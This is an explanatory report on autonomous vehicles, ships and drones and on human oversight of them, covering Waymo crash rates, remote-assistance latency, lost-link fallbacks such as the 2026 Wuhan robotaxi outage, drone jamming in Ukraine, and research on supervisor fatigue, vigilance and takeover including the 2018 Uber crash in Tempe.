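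Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues estimated 1.27, because they included the quieter suburbs around the bay and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90 percent below the first benchmark and still about 47 percent below the second. The second comparison is biased against Waymo, since its count includes injuries too slight for a police report.

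Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with a human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers that emergency braking roughly halves one kind of rear-end crash, which cannot explain the drop at intersections. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Another bias, which is harder to remove, is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

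Remote assistants were on call throughout Waymo's driverless operation, so the figures measure the car together with its remote staff, which is the combination Koopman cares about. None of them compares a supervised car with an unsupervised one. Waymo partly credits remote assistance for its ability to expand safely. The car's contribution cannbe separated from the staff's using the federal crash reports, because they put remote driving and remote assistance in one category. In the sample that Teoh and colleagues studied, all the crashes in that category involved cars from Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi service. Waymo's driverless crashes were listed under "none", although Waymo also uses remote assistants.

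The software must have avoided most of the sudden collisions by itself, because an assistant who takes seconds to answer cannot brake for a child who runs into the road. The assistants matter in slower decisions, such as whether to enter a half-closed lane. Their answers could prevent some crashes and cause others, but researchers would need the intervention rates that the companies withhold to find out.

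Waymo's crash record on the city streets where its cars now drive is strong evidence against requiring a person in the seat on safety grounds. An alert monitor might reduce crashes further, but nobody has shown that in a comparable trial. The record does not cover Waymo's competitors, which have published too little mileage for a comparison, or driving in snow, which is rare in the five areas. It does not settle the dispute between Markey and the industry, because Waymo's cars had remote help and Markey's demands concern how good that help must be. Crash counts also leave out incidents such as the fire engine's late arrival.

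### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has taken a position close to Markey's. While preparing its code for autonomous ships, its working groups agreed that every such ship must have a human master who is responsible for it and has the means to intervene. The master may be ashore, so a cargo ship could steer itself across an ocean with no crew aboard.

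In 2025, the IMO planned to adopt a voluntary version of the code in May 2026, learn from several years of use, and bring a mandatory version into force on January 1, 2032.

Ships need a responsible person more than taxis do, because a ship cannot simply stop. The IMO's maneuvering standard generally allows a ship 15 times its length to stop from near full speed with its engines in reverse, or 4.5 km for a 300-meter tanker. Once stopped, it drifts with the wind and current and may end up on rocks or across a shipping lane. But most dangers at sea develop over minutes, so a master ashore often has time to study the situation and send an order if the satellite connection is working.

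## What happens when the link fails

If a crewless ship loses its satellite connection, its master ashore can only wait while the ship does whatever its designers programmed for that situation. Engineers say a machine has a *lost link* when it can no longer exchange messages with its overseers, and they call its programmed response a *fallback*. Choosing a fallback is a kind of prior authorization, and it is awkward because designers don't know why the link will fail or what the machine will be doing when it does.

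### How links fail

Radio signals weaken with distance. In open air, a receiver twice as far away picks up a quarter of the power. Hills and buildings also block signals, so the operator of a small attack drone often loses video in the last seconds of a dive, when the drone drops below the treetops. On a mobile network, the link can be poor even when the signal is strong, for example when thousands of phones around a stadium compete for the same capacity.

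*Jamming* is deliberate radio noise on the frequencies a machine uses. The noise has to drown out the signal at the receiver, so the closer transmitter has an advantage. If an operator transmits from 10 km away and a jammer of equal power transmits from 1 km away, the noise reaches the drone about a hundred times stronger than the operator's commands.

*Spoofing* replaces a genuine signal with a false one. It works well against satellite navigation because the signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. It is harder to notice than jamming because the receiver keeps reporting a position. An Iranian engineer claimed that his country had captured an American RQ-170 spy drone this way in December 2011, but American officials blamed the loss on a malfunction.

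The link can also fail at the company's end. If the company's servers stop responding, a robotaxi with a perfect mobile connection has no remote help, and many cars can lose contact in the same minute.

### What a delay hides

A slow link is harder to recognize than a dead one because it keeps delivering pictures that look live. *Latency* is the delay between an event at one end of the link and its appearance or effect at the other. Waymo's typical one-way latency is 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

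Sending a picture to the remote assistant and getting an answer back takes 300 milliseconds, or 500 if the assistant is overseas. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 meters a second, so it moves about 4 meters during the shorter round trip and 7 during the longer one. If the assistant needs one second to react, the totals rise to about 18 and 21 meters. The one-second reaction adds about 14 meters, while moving the work overseas adds less than 3.

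The other companies' answers to Markey convert in the same way. Where a company gave a single figure, the delay in the table is assumed to be the same in both directions.

| Company | One-way delay | Round trip | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, average | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms | 2.8–3.9 m |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 300 ms | 4.2 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | 380 ms | 5.3 m |
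| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | 5.6 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | 500 ms | 6.9 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 666 ms | 9.3 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 1,000 ms | 13.9 m |

These figures are hard to compare because each company measured its own link and only some gave a worst case. Tesla's missing figures would matter more than most because its staff may drive the cars remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no comparable research on remote assistance.

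While a stopped car waits for an answer, the traffic around it keeps moving. A cyclist at 20 km/h covers almost 3 meters in half a second, so an answer based on the picture the car sent can be wrong by the time it arrives. Markey's office asks whether an outdated picture contributed to the Waymo school-bus incident. A typical delay is unlikely to have caused it, since a bus's stop sign stays out far longer than a quarter of a second. Network problems could cause a much longer delay, so worst-case figures are more useful than averages.

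Drones controlled by satellite have an unavoidably longer delay. A signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel up to a satellite in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 km high, and back down. Sending a picture to the operator and an order back to the drone therefore takes nearly half a second, plus any delay from the equipment. For this reason, the US Air Force long used crews near the runway, with a direct radio link, to take off and land its Reaper drones, and crews in the United States to control the rest of the flight.

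Designers also have to decide how long the signal must be missing before the system treats the link as lost. If the limit is ten seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 meters before its fallback begins. A half-second limit would start the fallback sooner, but the car might begin pulling over every time an underpass briefly blocks the signal.

### Stopping, pulling over, and the Wuhan outage

The simplest fallback is to stop in place. It assumes that a stationary machine is harmless, which depends entirely on where it stops.

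On the evening of March 31, 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping in traffic in Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number at 100 or more. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some cars standing in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

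One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang (2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*) that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road and customer service did not answer. About half an hour later, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then phoned more than 20 times before anyone picked up (ifeng, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). Police recorded no injuries, though online videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped taxis from behind.

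The only official explanation is a "system failure". The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that by late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in the driving software. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) said that either a communication fault or a flaw in the algorithms could have triggered a "safe stop".

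Lu's account fits Zhu's explanation, because a car that drives off the carriageway once the emergency system responds can still drive, but this is an inference from one passenger's story. If Zhu is right, the lost link explains why so many cars stopped together, but stopping in a live lane was a separate mistake. Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over.

Regulators treated the outage as a problem for the whole industry. Officials from three agencies, including the industry ministry, met representatives of cities with robotaxis and demanded a full safety review, according to EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026). In April the authorities stopped issuing new licenses, so companies could not add cars, start trials or enter new cities. The review ended in late June, and licensing resumed gradually. By August 3, passengers could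 again book Baidu's cars in three districts of Wuhan, ifeng reported.

China has since made its safety standard for automated driving mandatory from July 1, 2027. The earlier version was only a recommendation, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026), which lists a Baidu company among the drafters. Sun Hang, another drafter, explained the fallback rules to 唐 in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026). A Level 3 car should aim to stop at the roadside, out of the way of traffic. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, faces the stricter demand of aiming for a safe area clear of traffic. A June draft also required the car's own system to cope when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the outage.

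Pulling over is the better fallback, but it works only if there is somewhere to go and the software can get there alone. Elevated roads and tunnels may have no shoulder. Markey's office raises a harder case, in which a car loses its link just when it needs guidance to get out of danger. The problem that made it need help may also prevent the software from finding a safe place to stop. Rules written for one car also do not cover what happens when a hundred look for a parking space at once. Jack Stilgoe of University College London told the BBC that the outage showed the technology could "still go wrong in completely new ways", even if it is safer on average than human driving.

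### Circling, returning and flying on

An airplane cannot stop, so it can instead *loiter*, circling over one place until the link returns. This works for a brief dropout in safe airspace with plenty of fuel, but over an enemy the predictable path makes the aircraft an easier target, and if the link is gone for good, loitering only postpones the problem. Designers therefore tend to use several fallbacks in sequence. A drone might climb to improve reception, circle for ten minutes and then fly home.

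A drone can return home only if it can still determine its position, has enough fuel and has a clear route back. Spoofed navigation signals can lead it somewhere else. Near a front line, a drone that flies straight back may also show the enemy where its crew is hiding.

The fallback may not happen. On September 13, 2009, operators lost control of a US Air Force Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The Air Force said the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so the crew of another American aircraft shot it down over a remote part of the north. Later accounts add that after a missile wrecked the engine, the operators regained contact and steered the drone into a mountainside.

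On August 2, 2010, a Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight from southern Maryland. Instead of following its programmed lost-link procedure, it flew about 23 miles toward Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. The operators switched to another control station, recovered the link after roughly half an hour and brought the helicopter back undamaged. The Navy blamed a software fault.

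In both cases people had to step in to handle a situation that the fallback was meant to handle. Lost-link software rarely runs in ordinary service, so faults in it can go unnoticed for a long time. Engineers can look for them by cutting the link on purpose, but they can't test every place and moment at which the link might fail in service.

Some machines do better to continue to a set point. Under American flight rules, a pilot who loses radio contact in cloud generally continues along the cleared or expected route, and controllers keep other aircraft away from it. A crewless ship could also continue to a waiting area outside a port. This depends on other people predicting the route and keeping clear of it. It fails if another ship has anchored in the channel after the route was planned, unless the machine can detect the obstacle and go around it.

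### Self-destruction and continuing the attack

A drone that loses its link can also destroy itself to keep its equipment from the enemy. The standard example in favor is the RQ-170 that Iran displayed almost intact. But the link might have returned, and the wreckage may land on someone. Self-destruction also lets an enemy destroy a drone just by jamming its link, and a charge that fails to go off leaves live explosives for whoever finds the drone.

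The other option is to continue the attack, assuming that the target hasn't moved and is still lawful to hit. Carey's map of time and area limits is one way to support that assumption. Carey also quotes a British armed forces minister who said that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to take the human out "when required", which Carey considers a contradiction. A lost-link rule could reconcile the two statements by requiring approval while the link works and relying on prior authorization when it fails, but the enemy could then determine which rule applied by jamming the link.

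### Jamming in Ukraine

Jamming routinely cuts the link between drones and their operators along the front in Ukraine, Carey writes in the Lieber Institute article, and engineers have found several ways around it.

**Fiber-optic control** replaces the radio with a glass thread as thin as fishing line, which unwinds from a spool on the drone. Video and commands travel through the thread as light, so radio noise doesn't affect them, and the drone emits no radio signal for the enemy to trace. Russian forces began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed. However, the spool adds weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, and the length of the thread limits the drone's range. The thread can also snag on trees or snap in a sharp turn. Of all the answers to jamming, this one keeps the most human control, because the operator can still turn the drone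 away in the last second.

**Relays** carry the signal around obstacles. For example, a second drone can hover high above the operator and repeat the signal to an attacking drone beyond a hill. Relays help more with range and terrain than with jamming, because their own radio links can be jammed and the enemy has good reason to attack them.

**Terminal guidance** accepts that the link will fail near the end:

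1. The operator flies the drone toward the target by video and marks a vehicle on the screen.
2. The software stores the appearance of the marked patch and finds it again in each new frame.
3. It steers to keep the patch centered as the drone closes in.
4. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues to the target without the operator.

According to Carey, the operator's role often ends at lock-on, hundreds of meters from impact. A drone that locks on at 400 meters and flies at 100 km/h takes about 14 seconds to reach its target. In that time, a person walking at 5 km/h can cover 20 meters, enough to reach a targeted vehicle from a nearby house, and the operator may be unable to call the drone off.

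If the link fails during terminal guidance, the operator can no longer recall the drone. Gunners have always accepted this risk, because nobody can recall a shell either, and a shell takes as long or longer to land. Terminal guidance therefore keeps humans in control of the choice of target about as well as artillery does, unless the software loses the marked vehicle behind a barn and then picks out another that looks similar. Designers can prevent this by making the drone abort when it loses the marked object, though it will then miss more often.

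Ukraine's forces mostly use autonomy for limited tasks. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on the war in The Cipher Brief, describes full autonomy as rare and lists terminal guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance as the usual applications.

The reported gains from autonomous guidance are large, but the figures are uncertain. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, reported that autonomous navigation in the last stretch of flight raised the share of drones hitting their targets from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. A month earlier, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British defense institute RUSI estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the operator's skill. That implies a success rate of 20 to 40 percent, somewhat better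 than Bondar's figure for drones without autonomous navigation.

Neither estimate comes from a trial in which the same crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. Better-trained units may have received the guided drones first, or saved them for easier targets. Guidance still seems likely to help, because jamming can cut the link to a drone that needs a pilot until impact.

Even a smaller gain would be hard for an army to refuse. Raising the success rate from 15 to 75 percent cuts the average number of drones needed per hit from between six and seven to between one and two. The Cipher Brief puts the cheapest attack drones at about $400, so the cost per hit falls from around $2,700 to $530, excluding the price of the guidance unit. However, neither estimate includes an error rate for misidentified targets, so they don't show how many of the hits were on the right targets.

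### Groups of drones that lose their commander

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried a more ambitious approach in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program. One person would command a group of drones, which would divide the work among themselves using very little radio traffic.

In trials at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, which DARPA reported in March 2019, the drones faced real and simulated threats. They started under a commander's supervision. When the testers degraded or cut communications, the drones kept pursuing the mission's objectives without live human direction. They sent each other short messages about what they had found, reassigned tasks and reacted to threats outside the plan.

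The trials showed that a group can stay organized after it loses contact with its commander. Whether it should attack is a separate question. A drone that replans when it finds a new missile battery could avoid it, report it later or bomb it, and the same software could support any of these. Only bombing requires authorization to use force, and the commander would have had to give that authorization before the link failed, when nobody knew the battery was there.

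### When to continue and when to abort

Suppose the radar-hunting drone has found a signal that matches its target, but jamming cuts its radio link before the operator responds. Whoever wrote the drone's fallback instructions has in effect decided how much risk of error is acceptable. Decision theory can make that choice explicit.

Let *V* be the value of destroying the radar, *A* the cost of aborting and *H* the harm of striking the wrong thing, all in the same units. Let *p* be the chance that the match is wrong. On average, continuing is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pH*, and aborting is worth −*A*. Continuing is better when

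(1 − *p*)*V* − *pH* > −*A*, which rearranges to *p* < (*V* + *A*) ÷ (*V* + *H*).

Some invented numbers show how the limit moves.

| Situation | V | A | H | Continue only if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar on an empty plateau | 10 | 2 | 100 | 10.9% |
| Same radar at the edge of a town | 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Radar on the plateau, with friendly aircraft about to come into its range | 50 | 2 | 100 | 34.7% |

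The chance of error also grows as the operator's last information gets older. If that chance is 2 percent when the link fails and rises by one percentage point a minute, the drone may continue for almost nine minutes if it is over the plateau, but should abort at once if it is at the edge of the town.

The formula counts the full loss from aborting, *A*, even when the match was wrong. This is reasonable if aborting means losing the drone, but it makes no sense for a ship under attack, which loses nothing by holding fire if the approaching object is an airliner. With *V* at 10, *A* at 500 and *H* at 300, the limit is 165 percent, so the ship could fire at an aircraft it knew to be harmless. If *A* counts only when the threat is real, the limit becomes (*V* + *A*) ÷ (*V* + *A* + *H*), or 63 percent.

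Even a limit of 63 percent would let the ship fire at something that is probably harmless. The formula lets a valuable enough target justify almost any risk of error. On the plateau, raising *V* to 1,000 lifts the limit to 91 percent. This conflicts with the laws of war. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that he is, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The price of a lost drone may not belong in the calculation either, because proportionality weighs civilian harm only against a "concrete and direct" military advantage. A lawful version would need a ceiling on *p* that does not depend on *V*, and a separate term for harm to bystanders when the match is correct.

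Others object to the trade itself because the attacker gains *V*, while the people at risk from *H* are often civilians who get nothing and never agreed to it. Heyns's argument about dignity also applies, since the formula assigns a number to a family in a truck without anyone considering them. Small probabilities of error add up too, so if drones make 1,000 attacks with an average error chance of 5 percent, about 50 will hit the wrong target.

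The best defense of the formula is that a programmer who sets a drone to continue after losing its link accepts some chance of error whether or not anyone writes down a limit, possibly without knowing what that chance is. Written numbers at least let lawyers and investigators dispute them. The formula seems most useful for ruling out attacks. If an attack fails the test even on generous assumptions, the drone should abort, but passing the test doesn't make an attack lawful.

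The formula leaves out how the enemy will respond to the drone's fallback. If drones always abort when jammed, the enemy can protect any radar with a cheap jammer. If they always continue, jamming removes the human veto, and an enemy willing to put decoys among civilians could use the resulting deaths as propaganda.

### Planning for silence in nuclear war

Nuclear planners have faced the most extreme case of a lost link, in which silence may mean that the government has been destroyed. Britain and the Soviet Union handled it very differently.

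Each new British prime minister handwrites a letter to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, and a copy goes into a safe on each boat. A commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and left nobody with the authority to give orders. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The options are said to include retaliating, holding fire, using the commander's own judgment and joining an allied navy. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so the public doesn't learn what they contained.

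The Soviet system, called Perimeter, went into service in 1985. The researcher Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman gathered accounts of roughly how it worked from people who had worked on Soviet nuclear forces. Leaders would activate it during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, shaking and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while the system checked whether its links to the military leadership still worked. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered and rejected a version with no people in it.

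Both arrangements rely on prior authorization and leave a person to act on it. But a British commander who hears nothing must look for more evidence, and has time to because the submarine is hidden and can wait for days. Under Perimeter, silence was part of the evidence of an attack and moved the officers closer to a launch, and missiles in fixed silos might not survive a long wait. Perimeter may still have made a hasty decision less likely at an earlier stage, because a Soviet leader who saw a doubtful radar warning could wait, since retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved real and he was killed.

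## What fatigue, boredom and sudden takeover do to human supervisors

The officers in the Perimeter bunker had to stay ready for an emergency that might never come. Many people who oversee machines have a milder version of the same job, and even with a perfect communication link, they can miss the moment when they need to step in. This can happen for several reasons that are easy to confuse. A supervisor may have slept only four hours. Someone who slept well may still begin to miss faint signals within half an hour of starting to watch a screen. An operator with nothing to do may pick up a phone. And a rested, attentive person may still not understand the situation when suddenly given control. More sleep solves only the first of these problems, so a rule about supervisors needs to specify which problem it addresses.

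### Short of sleep

In *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (1997), Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid kept 40 people awake for 28 hours and, on another occasion, gave them alcohol at regular intervals. After 17 hours awake, they did about as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as they did at a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for drivers in much of Europe.

The effects of short nights accumulate, and people judge them poorly. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, limited volunteers to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, their attention lapsed as often as after one or two nights without sleep, yet they rated themselves only slightly sleepy. A supervisor's claim to be fit for duty is therefore weak evidence that they are.

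US Air Force crews flying Predator drones worked rotating shifts because the aircraft stayed up day and night. Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed crews who had already reported severe fatigue, after the Air Force had adjusted their shifts (*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System Crewmembers*, 2008). Fatigue had not fallen significantly, and about 40 percent of the crew members reported a moderate to high chance of falling asleep while operating an armed drone. These are self-reports, so they don't show how often anyone fell asleep or what mistakes followed. Still, the results show that changing shifts may not be enough to produce rested crews.

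### Half an hour on watch

The study of watchkeeping began with British airmen missing German submarines on their radar screens. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was asked to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. The men were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched.

Mackworth built a test in which the pointer on a blank clock face moved one small step every second. Volunteers had to report when it jumped two steps instead, which happened 12 times in each half hour of a two-hour session. In results he published in 1948, they missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the last. Later experiments found the same decline, called the *vigilance decrement*. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it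 comes in the first 15, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

The volunteers still caught more than 70 percent of the jumps at the end. How much the decline matters depends on how serious a miss would be and whether there will be a second chance to notice.

Psychologists have argued for 60 years about what declines. They usually use *signal detection theory*, which assumes that each glance gives the observer an impression of some strength, and that the observer reports a signal if the impression passes a threshold. Impressions vary at random, so background events sometimes pass the threshold and real signals sometimes fall short of it. Researchers use *d′* for the difference between the average strength of impressions from signals and from background events, measured in standard deviations.

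In the invented example below, *d′* starts at 2 and the observer's threshold is one standard deviation above the average background impression. Each of three changes reduces detections by the same amount.

| What has changed | Signals caught | False alarms per background event |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: start of the watch | 84% | 16% |
| The observer wants stronger evidence (threshold rises to 1.5) | 69% | 7% |
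| Signals are harder to tell from background (*d′* falls to 1.5) | 69% | 16% |
| The observer isn't looking for 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

Early experiments disagreed about which of these happens, as Klein and Feltmate recount in *The vigilance decrement* (2025). Some found that observers became more cautious, others that they became worse at telling signals from background. A common compromise was that caution explains most of the decline when events come slowly, and lost sensitivity matters more when they come fast. Klein and Feltmate point out that this is now in doubt, because many experiments produced few false alarms, which makes the measurement unreliable, and because a person who looks away or daydreams can produce results that look like a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity.

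The right remedy depends on why an observer misses signals. Feedback might correct an observer who has become too cautious, but it won't help much if the signals are too faint. A camera pointed at the eyes helps only if the observer is looking away.

The clock test also differs from much modern supervision because the double jump was silent and brief. A machine that detects a problem can sound an alarm, and people generally keep watch better by ear than by eye, and best with both. The vigilance decrement is most dangerous when the machine makes a mistake without detecting it, because no alarm sounds and the supervisor must notice something small on an ordinary-looking screen.

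### Too little to do

Boredom can make people stop watching altogether. In an Air Force study from 2006, 92 percent of Predator pilots reported moderate to total boredom.

Mary Cummings and colleagues simulated a long, quiet shift in *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (2013). Volunteers spent four hours overseeing several simulated vehicles that mostly ran themselves, and the software prompted them for input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, the volunteers were distracted for almost half the session.

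Distraction did not always make them perform badly, though. The best performer paid attention most of the time, but the runner-up scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of the session. He turned back to the screen often enough to help when the software required his input. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

That result is encouraging for jobs in which a problem can wait a minute or two, such as correcting a ship that is drifting slowly off course. It is not encouraging for supervising a car, because a car can crash well within the minute between looks.

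### When control suddenly arrives

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate. These include taking over in an emergency, when the operator will be out of practice because the machine normally does the work. The emergency is also likely to be unusual, since the machine would have handled a routine one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

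A supervisor can be awake, skilled and looking at the screen, and still understand the situation poorly. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had volunteers choose routes for a car with the help of a program that recommended decisions. Some volunteers made every choice themselves, some got advice or had to approve the program's choice, and some only watched it choose. Then the program failed. People who had relied on full automation took longer to make their next decisions and understood the situation less well. They had seen the same information as everyone else, so they had probably stopped working out what it meant. The effect was smaller among people who had kept part of the decision.

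For cars, researchers measure *takeover time*, from the car's request that the driver take over until the driver acts, such as by braking or steering. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or doing something else that occupied their eyes, if the alert was only visual, if they had not practiced a takeover earlier in the experiment, and if the situation was less urgent. Some of the long times are therefore not alarming, because the drivers had no reason to hurry.

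At 30 m/s, a motorway speed, a car covers 90 meters in three seconds. If the driver then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², the car needs another 64 meters to stop. A rule based on the average driver would also fail the many drivers who are slower than average.

Drivers also need time to drive well after they retake the controls. Christian Gold and colleagues, in *"Take over!"* (2013), gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but drove worse, braking harder and checking their mirrors less. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. A car at 30 m/s travels more than a kilometer in that time, and a log would record the human as in control throughout.

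Better alerts can help supervisors take over faster, but may make their control less steady. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which vibrating seats shortened takeover times but made steering somewhat less steady. In the paper's own experiment, 18 people monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone, which other vehicles then approached from several directions. The participants had camera pictures, vibrations from a vest that indicated where each vehicle was, or both, and rated their own awareness after each trial.

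The drone was harder to monitor because threats could come from above and below, and participants reported a higher workload for it. With pictures alone, their average awareness score was 16.0 for the drone and 21.3 for the car. With the vest alone, their score for the drone rose to 21.5, and their workload did not change significantly.

So people felt more aware with the screens switched off than with the cameras alone. The vest may have helped because it told them directly where the danger was. But as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of rating follows people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. Each trial also began with about ten quiet seconds before a sound announced the hazard, and participants could take as long as they liked to answer. The experiment is useful for designing displays, but it didn't test how people perform in the third hour of a night shift.

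### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

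| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", not expected to cross the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around | Looking down |
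| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; software detects an emergency and holds back its braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering switches the software off | Turns the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

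The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB concluded that fatigue was not a factor. The operator had had the chance to sleep for seven hours and had been driving for about 45 minutes. She was not looking at the road, so her lapse differed from the one Mackworth studied, in which people look at the display and still miss the signal. She had completed the same loop in self-driving mode 73 times, and the investigators called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the decline in attention that comes with using a machine that seldom fails.

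About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had sounded an alert that its software was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later. That was probably an easier situation, but it shows that she could respond to an alert. In the emergency the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

Uber had removed several other protections. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Then a new tablet made recording simpler, and Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its system on, assuming perfect sensors. The car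 avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second braking delay to prevent hard stops after false alarms. They expected the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

The company also recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the rest.

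Prosecutors later charged the operator and not the company, but the failure of supervision reflected the engineering as much as her conduct. People are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, as the NTSB put it, and Uber had made one person its main protection in an emergency.

### One pilot awake

Airline flying is the best-studied case of skilled people supervising reliable automation, and airliners normally have two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flies alone, so that fewer pilots are needed on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this would be as safe as today's flights.

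Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, conclude that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA will need more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead with single-pilot flights.

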